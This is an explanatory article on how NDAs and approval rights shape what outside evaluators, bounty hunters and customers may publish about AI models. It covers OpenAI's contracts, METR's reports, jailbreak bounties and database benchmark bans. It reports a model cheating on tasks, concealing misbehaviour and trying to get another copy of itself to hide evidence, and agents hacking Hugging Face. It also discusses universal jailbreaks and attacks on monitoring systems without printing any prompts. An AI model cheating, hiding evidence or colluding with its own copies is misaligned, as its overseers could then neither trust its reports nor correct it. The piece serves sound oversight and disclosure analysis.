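OpenAI calls the three passages "illustrative excerpts". Two use "Supplier" for the evaluator. The other uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so it probably comes from a different agreement. OpenAI does not say which evaluators signed which wording.

The passage on research publications lets evaluators use their own work in research and academic papers, as long as the use is non-commercial and they don't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. They must also submit the text for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Read literally, this requirement applies even to a report that contains nothing confidential.

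Confidential information here includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models output, and any work the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. Suppose an evaluator runs a deception test on an unreleased model and finds that the model lies in a fifth of cases. The transcripts and the finding would be OpenAI's confidential information, even if the evaluator wrote the test without OpenAI's help.

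The general definition of confidential information is broader. It covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology, all of the evaluator's work product, and the terms of the contract, with no distinction between work on released and unreleased models. The evaluator may use this information only to carry out the job for OpenAI.

The "Researcher" passage is the least restrictive of the three. The duty of confidence ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher may publish non-commercial work if OpenAI approves it in writing or if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

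| | Research publications | General definition | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from an unreleased version | Confidential, and need written approval | Confidential | Confidential for two years unless OpenAI approves, longer for trade secrets |
| Results from the released version | Still need written approval | Still confidential unless already public | Free to publish non-commercially |
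| Time limit | None stated | None stated | Two years, except for trade secrets |
| Disclosure required by law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed, but OpenAI may take part in the proceeding |

So the effect of a model's release depends on the wording. Suppose an evaluator tests an early version in July and OpenAI releases the finished model in August. With the exceptions, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public model and publish the new results without OpenAI's approval. The July results stay confidential because the exception expressly excludes versions that never became generally available. The research passage also keeps the July results confidential, since it treats "versions and snapshots" as separate models, but it requires approval to publish the repeat test's results too.

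If the July version behaved worse than the one on sale, the public will hear of it only if OpenAI agrees. OpenAI could reply that nobody outside the company can use the July version, so its faults harm no customer. That answer is reasonable for a fault that OpenAI fixed, but weaker for a model that the company's own staff and systems keep using. The non-profit evaluator METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before any public release.

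The two-year limit also helps less than it might. The period starts when the information is disclosed, and it isn't clear when a result that the evaluator produced itself counts as disclosed. METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out less than eleven months apart, so by the time a finding is two years old, OpenAI will usually have replaced the model several times.

An evaluator can avoid the contract by waiting for the product's release and testing the public version. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR ran on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. An evaluator who did this with an OpenAI model would normally not get the raw chain of thought or the versions with fewer safeguards, which are the reasons to sign the contract.

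The excerpts do not specify a deadline for OpenAI's answer or the grounds on which it may refuse, and they do not mention voluntary reports to a regulator. Clauses outside the excerpts may cover these points.

### METR's reports on three OpenAI models

METR's reports are the best public evidence of how OpenAI uses its right of approval. METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and each report includes a "note on independence". In the two later notes, METR says that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

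Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts to the GPT-5 report in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post. METR had removed:

- further details and the exact wording of an "assurance checklist";
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the public one.

Sato added that none of this had affected the report's conclusions or tone.

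The checklist is probably the most important item. METR asked OpenAI a set of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A test score can mislead if, for example, the developer has trained the model to hide its reasoning. Only the developer knows whether it has done this, so METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's answers, and readers could not see exactly what OpenAI said.

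METR was more open about this in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, which lists each assumption beside a summary of what OpenAI told METR. OpenAI said, for instance, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR had not verified these statements. METR also assumed that OpenAI's models would remain below a certain level of ability over the next six months. The only support listed in the table for this is that OpenAI "shared confidential information", which gives readers nothing to assess.

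The report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that OpenAI approves some unflattering material for publication. METR normally estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so often that the estimate became almost meaningless. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It also reported that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that in incidents inside OpenAI the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

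METR could probably have published the cheating rate without permission, since it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But it knew of the internal incidents because OpenAI had described them, and OpenAI let METR report this. That permission is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company had an obvious commercial reason to keep the incidents quiet and, as METR reads the contract, a legal right to do so.

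METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone in response to OpenAI's review, and made no other changes it considered problematic. It had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety. But METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

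METR based at least one of its main conclusions about Sol partly on confidential benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model would not fully automate AI research, and it used the scores because its own measurements were so uncertain. The judgement was reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to object. If the same scores had suggested that the model was dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so.

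All three reports came to broadly reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risk. They are good evidence that OpenAI did not use its review to soften findings it could accept. METR has not published a report concluding that a model was too dangerous to release, so these reports are not evidence of how OpenAI would handle one.

METR lists no evaluation of an OpenAI model newer than Sol, although it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Readers cannot tell from the list whether METR has not tested a later OpenAI model or has tested one and not published the results. METR's precautions add to this uncertainty. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved receive information about unreleased models, including which developer METR is working with, and they use codenames.

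### The arguments over review

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and to check the facts. The first reason is stronger for evaluators than for most early users, because raw chains of thought may reveal how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which all test AI models, as examples of work published after its review.

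Fact-checking is harder to leave to the company being tested, because whether a test exaggerates a risk can also be described as a question of accuracy, and the developer has an interest in the answer. OpenAI's stated purpose is therefore broader than METR's informal understanding, which mentions only confidentiality and intellectual property. Developers know their own systems and do catch real errors, so evaluators should ask for their comments. They could do this without giving the developer a veto, much as drug companies' contracts with researchers sometimes distinguish a right to comment from a right to approve.

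OpenAI also says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company. METR goes further and accepts no payment, though it does get free use of the models, which OpenAI counts as compensation and METR does not. Neither policy removes the fear of losing access, which evaluators share with beta testers.

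METR defends review on similar grounds to OpenAI's. It sees value in developers being able to share technical details in confidence, and calls it "very reasonable" for them to check that a report does not accidentally reveal those details. It describes the Sol evaluation as a way to try out outside testing without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Because the evaluation was not part of such a relationship, METR warns the public not to treat it as robust oversight or rely on METR to hold OpenAI to account.

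That warning can easily get lost when other people quote the result. OpenAI's guidance for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), could have required it. The guidance calls for reports to describe, subject to confidentiality, the claim under test, the model version, the budget, the methods and the checks for cheating. Readers need these details to interpret a score. But the guidance does not call for reports to state who had to approve them, and readers need to know that to interpret the absence of bad news.

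### An investigation within limits that OpenAI set

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that the Sora protesters had used. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which also describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI had agreed to this disclosure at the outset.

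OpenAI could redact any non-public information, which covered nearly everything the investigators saw. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

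Where they could, the investigators agreed with OpenAI on wording to describe what was missing. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. An ordinary approved report does not list what was removed.

The investigators were less firm about tone than METR had been in June. After feedback from OpenAI, they corrected errors but also edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their drafting and redaction decisions. This pressure would have existed even if the contract had given OpenAI no rights. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, and there's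 no sign that OpenAI asked them to change one.

The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the whole period.) OpenAI had disclosed related events from before and after those dates, but they were out of scope. The parties agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

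OpenAI's own report covered a longer period, but the outside evaluators did not check it or see it before publication. Their investigation therefore gave the public no independent check on what OpenAI said about the excluded questions.

In some respects, OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had first offered. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. After they noted in a draft that their data were incomplete, it supplied a much larger set of records. The prospect of that limitation being published may have helped persuade OpenAI to share more, although it may simply have wanted a better report.

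Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejects the idea that intellectual property justifies tight limits on outsiders. In a comment in AI Now's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Khlaaf points out that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison is a good answer to a developer that refuses access, but it doesn't settle what assessors may publish, since people who inspect reactors or aircraft also have to keep some of what they learn confidential.

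METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI for an exercise like METR's earlier one at Anthropic. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR announced on 22 October that the pair had found new vulnerabilities.

### Reports that developers could not veto

OpenAI has taken part in an assessment without a right to approve the result. In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company could decide which of its own non-public information METR disclosed, but none could approve the report as a whole.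 The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly could have started small operations of this kind, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. No company could veto that conclusion. This makes it hard to argue that a developer must control a whole report to keep its secrets safe. Yet a few months later, OpenAI again required approval of the whole text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

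Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing METR's private findings, readers would not have known, just as they would not know about the unpublished pilots in the invented example.

METR also allowed companies to redact or anonymise information, and told readers only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It concedes that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any notice in the text. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That is understandable if it wants all four to take part again, but customers choosing between their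 products would want a comparison.

Anthropic has let METR publish an unfavourable review. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR examined the argument using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Because this finding concerns a developer's central safety claim, it is a stronger test of editorial freedom than any of METR's three OpenAI reports.

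Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted version of another report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if the public version changed in a way that materially affected its opinions. Readers cannot see the redacted passages, but they at least know that someone outside the company has compared the two versions.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic writes the safety case and METR criticises it, so the comparison with OpenAI is not exact. Anthropic permitted the reviews, but it may have had a contractual right to object. The reviews still show that a company can share confidential material with an evaluator and let it publish a negative verdict.

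METR's confidentiality policy also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They may discuss specific points that public evidence supports, but should avoid blanket statements about a company. The rule makes sense because a general opinion from someone with inside access can reveal what that person has seen. But it also prevents some of the people who know most about a developer's safety work from saying publicly whether they trust it.

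### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published results unfavorable to developers. When it tested GPT-5.5, its red teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeated the model's safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI describes the finding in its guidance for evaluators. In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a critical account of how an Anthropic model behaved in one of the institute's tests.

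So unfavourable results can be published, including by testers who need a developer's cooperation. Their publication is weaker evidence about the terms of that cooperation. METR's report on Sol was also unflattering, although OpenAI had the right to block parts of it. The October case had also affected people outside the test, which would have made it hard for anyone to keep quiet about it.

The excerpts that OpenAI published may not apply to governments. OpenAI mentions its work with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately from its contracts with outside assessors. For any such agreement, a reader would need to know whether the developer can only comment on a draft, remove confidential details, or stop publication altogether.

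A government can also withhold test results, even without a developer's NDA. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, which arranges public tests of AI. The researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

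They also wrote a report, which the government never published. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, and hints at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, when the US presidency changed hands. Wired reported on the exercise that August. The Decoder says the reason for not publishing was reportedly political, and adds that new federal guidelines called for the same kind of testing.

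The participant's hint and the press reports don't prove why officials held the report back, and neither source attributes the decision to an objection from a company whose system the researchers had attacked. For users of those systems, the effect was much the same as if a developer had refused to approve publication, because the details of the flaws stayed unpublished. But the participant was able to say openly that the report existed and what it was about, so outsiders at least know that it was withheld.

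## Jailbreak bounties and permanent silence

Anyone with an account can try to get round a public model's safeguards, so many jailbreaks come from people who have agreed only to the ordinary terms of use. Some of them want to tell the developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders who report certain jailbreaks. When the jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, the programme rules include an NDA. At Anthropic, participants must stay silent even about flaws the company has already fixed.

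### How software security handles disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that exposes users' passwords. Under coordinated disclosure, the case would normally go like this:

1. The researcher privately sends the browser's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and starts on a fix, and the two sides agree how long the researcher will wait.
3. The maker releases the fix.
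4. The researcher publishes an account of the flaw.

The agreed delay, called an embargo, is temporary. If the maker ignores the report, the researcher can publish when the embargo ends, which gives the maker a reason to act quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months and that the researcher could still warn other affected companies in private. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well but also have a stake in changing it.

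When a flaw affects many companies' products, someone needs to coordinate their response. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has done this since 1988, when the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. CERT/CC takes in reports, arranges fixes with all the affected companies under an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Since July 2026, the tool that accompanies *FLARE-AI* has sent reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers can choose not to engage.

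Some AI organisations have set themselves deadlines of this kind. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to publish most security flaws in public systems within 60 days of telling the developer. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. It counts universal jailbreaks as security flaws. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. That policy does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own products.

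### What the weapons bounties keep secret

In July 2025, OpenAI opened a bounty for jailbreaks that drew biological weapons information from its ChatGPT agent. It told applicants that its NDA would cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI used the same wording in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions, and in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

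The NDA covers almost everything participants might report. They cannot publish their prompts or the model's answers ("completions"), which is sensible when the subject is biological weapons. But they also cannot announce that an attack worked or say how long OpenAI took to reply. The NDA covers failed attempts too, so someone who attacked the model for weeks without success cannot vouch for its safeguards. OpenAI can presumably still describe the results itself.

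In July 2026 OpenAI made the GPT-5.5 bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants still have to sign an NDA. The announcements give no end date for the duty of silence. The NDA may contain one, as at least one of OpenAI's contracts with researchers does, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the NDA.

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for an invitation-only round on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose any jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" outside it without the company's express consent, according to the terms Barton-Cooper and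 Gleave quote.

Coordinated disclosure also requires silence before a fix, but the words in brackets extend it to after the fix, when the finder would normally publish. Anthropic can consent, and may do so readily, but it does not seem to publish how often it refuses.

Secrecy was easier to justify in Anthropic's 2025 round than in OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, because Anthropic was giving participants early access to safeguards still in development, while OpenAI had already released GPT-5. Someone outside OpenAI's bounty could have found the same jailbreak on the public model and posted it.

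It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's clause, read literally, forbids it. OpenAI's NDA covers the prompt, so a participant who sent that prompt to Anthropic would be sharing confidential material. The participant could argue that an attack on a different company's model is a separate finding, but few people would want to risk a legal dispute with OpenAI over it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. Someone who entered the same jailbreak in both bounties might breach both NDAs.

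The developer that receives the report could warn other developers. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement to share such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the agreement is used. Until then, a participant who has promised silence has little way of knowing whether other developers received the warning.

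A finder who can tell every affected company still cannot make them disclose at the same time. In late July 2026, the evaluator Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regarded this as one issue, but the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. These were incidents rather than jailbreaks. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could have proposed a single disclosure date.

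### The Fable 5 programme

Anthropic has a much more open programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. The programme grew out of a dispute with the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

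On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Her account is useful support because she had less at stake than Anthropic, but readers without a copy of the findings had to take both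 accounts on trust.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Also on 30 June, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers could report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

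Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

| | OpenAI's biological bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Invited researchers | Anyone |
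| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication after a fix | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes, once both sides agree on timing |
| Warning another developer | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | None |

Finders still need Anthropic to agree a date, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline after which finders could publish without agreement. The company's bounty for ordinary security flaws has the same weakness. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict them from telling other organisations about similar flaws in those organisations' services. But it also asks them to disclose nothing about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may. When Anthropic is the finder, its target is 30 or 45 days, and it could offer outsiders a similar limit.

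Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats cyber and weapons jailbreaks so differently. The timing fits, because Anthropic announced the programme on the day the controls ended. Custom may also have played a part. The security researchers Anthropic wanted to attract are used to coordinated disclosure and might have ignored a programme that required an NDA. Anthropic could argue that weapons information is more dangerous to release. That would justify withholding the model's answers indefinitely, but it doesn't explain why a finder cannot say that a jailbreak once existed.

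After the dispute, Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

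This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, and it supports an embargo. But it assumes that nobody else has found the same technique, which the reporter's silence cannot guarantee. Anthropic can partly correct for this by raising the final rating if the calculation seems too low.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

In August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programmes covered conventional security problems, such as a flaw that lets one user into another's account.

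Google's reason was that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found nowhere to describe a method of attack rather than a particular bad answer, and they got no acknowledgement when they used the thumbs-down button. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's June classifier, which the company trained in under three weeks, gives their argument some support. But it targeted one reported technique, and Google could fairly reply that this leaves the general problem unsolved.

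SpaceXAI told people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says the only response was an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted without answering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a record that a developer knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

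The public bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hijacked AI agents, but referred researchers with jailbreaks to its private campaigns. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the case in writing that a researcher outside the weapons bounties has nowhere safe to report. Still, it is unclear what protection Anthropic gives people who use that address. Its safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, covers work that follows the rules of the security bounty, and those rules put jailbreaks out of scope.

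Google does not appear to have reversed its exclusion since August. In October it temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). That programme concerns software flaws, but an open channel for jailbreaks could easily attract a similar surge. This is a good reason to vet applicants or demand proof that an attack works, neither of which requires an NDA.

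In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws to as much as $172,000 with bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions no change for jailbreaks. It is unclear whether Meta or SpaceXAI has changed its rules.

### The risk of publishing too much

If a published jailbreak unlocks instructions for a weapon, the first person to copy it may do more harm than any public discussion could offset. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. They agree with the developers that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed.

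AI developers also have a reason to be more cautious about publishing jailbreaks than software makers are about publishing flaws. Anthropic says the security community has long believed that responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Part of that benefit comes from users learning that they need to install a patch. A chatbot's developer can change the safeguards on its own servers without users doing anything, so publication does less to protect them.

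A fix can also be incomplete, as Labenz found with the phishing prompt. Other companies' models may still be vulnerable after the first developer has acted, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work). The exact prompt can therefore stay dangerous long after the first developer has closed the report.

These are good arguments for withholding prompts and harmful answers, possibly forever. They are much weaker arguments against publishing a general account that gives the model, the kind of harm, the severity, and the dates of the report and the fix, because those details don't give an attacker a working prompt. The account might still encourage someone to try the same model, so the finder should leave out any hint of the method and wait to publish until other affected developers have had time to act.

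SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an example of such an account. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested versions of the model before OpenAI released it on 17 November. An early version, tested with a separate layer of safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

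SecureBio published this on 2 December, 15 days after the release. OpenAI had less to fear from publication than if the report had described a successful attack on the finished product, because the weakness was not a jailbreak and the full safeguards had always covered it. But readers learned what had gone wrong and that OpenAI had responded, and the summary contained nothing an attacker could copy. OpenAI has also publicly described the UK institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which is closer to the bounty cases.

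Transluce's policy makes a similar distinction. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, and may give developers more detail than it gives the public. It also concedes that a binding NDA can prevent it from following the policy at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing bounty NDAs along these lines.

Broad NDAs may even lead to more working jailbreaks in public, if finders post their discoveries instead of signing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many publish on X, and quote an online commenter who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the NDA "a lot to ask". Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". None of this shows how many people the NDAs deter. Some who post jailbreaks want attention and would have posted them under any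 rules, and a $50,000 reward probably persuades others to sign.

The NDAs make developers' safety claims harder to check. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Someone who later reported one through the cyber programme could eventually disclose it publicly. A participant in the weapons bounty who knew that a similar claim about biological safeguards was false would need Anthropic's consent to correct it, even after the flaw was fixed.

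## Business customers, published test results and the US rule for hospital software

A company that uses an AI system every day can learn how often it fails at ordinary tasks, which few red teamers or bounty hunters find out. The company's contract may forbid it to publish this. Database makers put similar bans in their licences decades before today's AI developers existed. By contrast, a US federal rule from 2020 limits what makers of hospital software can forbid their customers to disclose.

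### The DeWitt clause

In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to measure how well commercial databases performed. With Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, he wrote a standard set of tests, the Wisconsin Benchmark, ran it on several products and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of the department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept him. Michael Stonebraker, who had helped create a database called Ingres, also called to complain, but he and DeWitt stayed friends, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*.

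Oracle responded by changing its licence to ban publishing benchmarks of its database without its approval, as SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* recounts. The industry calls this a DeWitt clause, after the man it was meant to stop from publishing such results.

DeWitt recalled that "everybody soon inserted this clause", apart from IBM, which still had no such ban when he spoke to eWeek. Microsoft let customers test its SQL Server database, but the licence restricted sharing the results. ITPro Today's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* quotes the wording: "You may not disclose the results of any benchmark test" to a third party without Microsoft's written approval.

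Vendors reasonably worried that a tester who got a database's many settings wrong, by accident or on purpose, could make a good product look slow. Someone from the industry told ITPro Today that the clause existed to stop such results from spreading. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) describes another argument, that reviewers who have to ask permission first will get the latest version and its documentation, and so write more accurate reviews. Both are good reasons for testers to consult the vendor and publish their settings. But they don't justify a veto, which a vendor could also use to block a careful test with an embarrassing result.

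Bans on publishing test results harmed researchers as well as customers. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* calls such bans "a major impediment to database research". Several researchers had considered challenging them in court, but none had done so. The case that reached court concerned a magazine review of security software.

### The ruling against Network Associates

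Network Associates banned reviews of its software as well as benchmarks. One of its two clauses, which Bradner (2003) reprints, read, "The customer will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent". When Network World Fusion reviewed one of the company's products anyway, Network Associates demanded a retraction and accused the magazine of breaking the licence. New York's attorney general investigated and sued the company.

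In January 2003 Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the attorney general. Bowman's *Court* (2003), a CNET report, says she called the ban "deceptive" because it falsely implied that publishing reviews was illegal. Shafer prohibited Network Associates from using the ban and told it to inform the attorney general before using any other language restricting reviews. She also asked for sales records to calculate a fine. The company replied that it had only wanted people to review current versions, and DWW's *Judge Rules License Agreements Can't Restrict Product Reviews* (2003) reports that it planned to appeal.

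The decision was narrow. Shafer relied on New York's law against deceptive business practices, not on the attorney general's argument that the ban violated rights to free speech and fair use. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) adds that the restrictions were unenforceable because they were in a notice separate from the licence agreement. A vendor that put the same words inside the agreement could argue that the ruling did not apply to it. New York's Supreme Court is also a trial court, so judges elsewhere did not have to follow its decision.

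FindLaw called the decision novel and said it should at least serve as a warning to vendors. Many seem not to have changed their terms. Databricks, which sells systems for storing and analysing data, still had a DeWitt clause 18 years later.

### Vendors that dropped the ban

Databricks dropped its clause restricting the publication of test results in November 2021, during an argument with its competitor Snowflake. It had published an excellent result for its own product on a standard test and a much worse one for Snowflake's, while its terms still restricted others from publishing tests of Databricks. It announced the change in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021).

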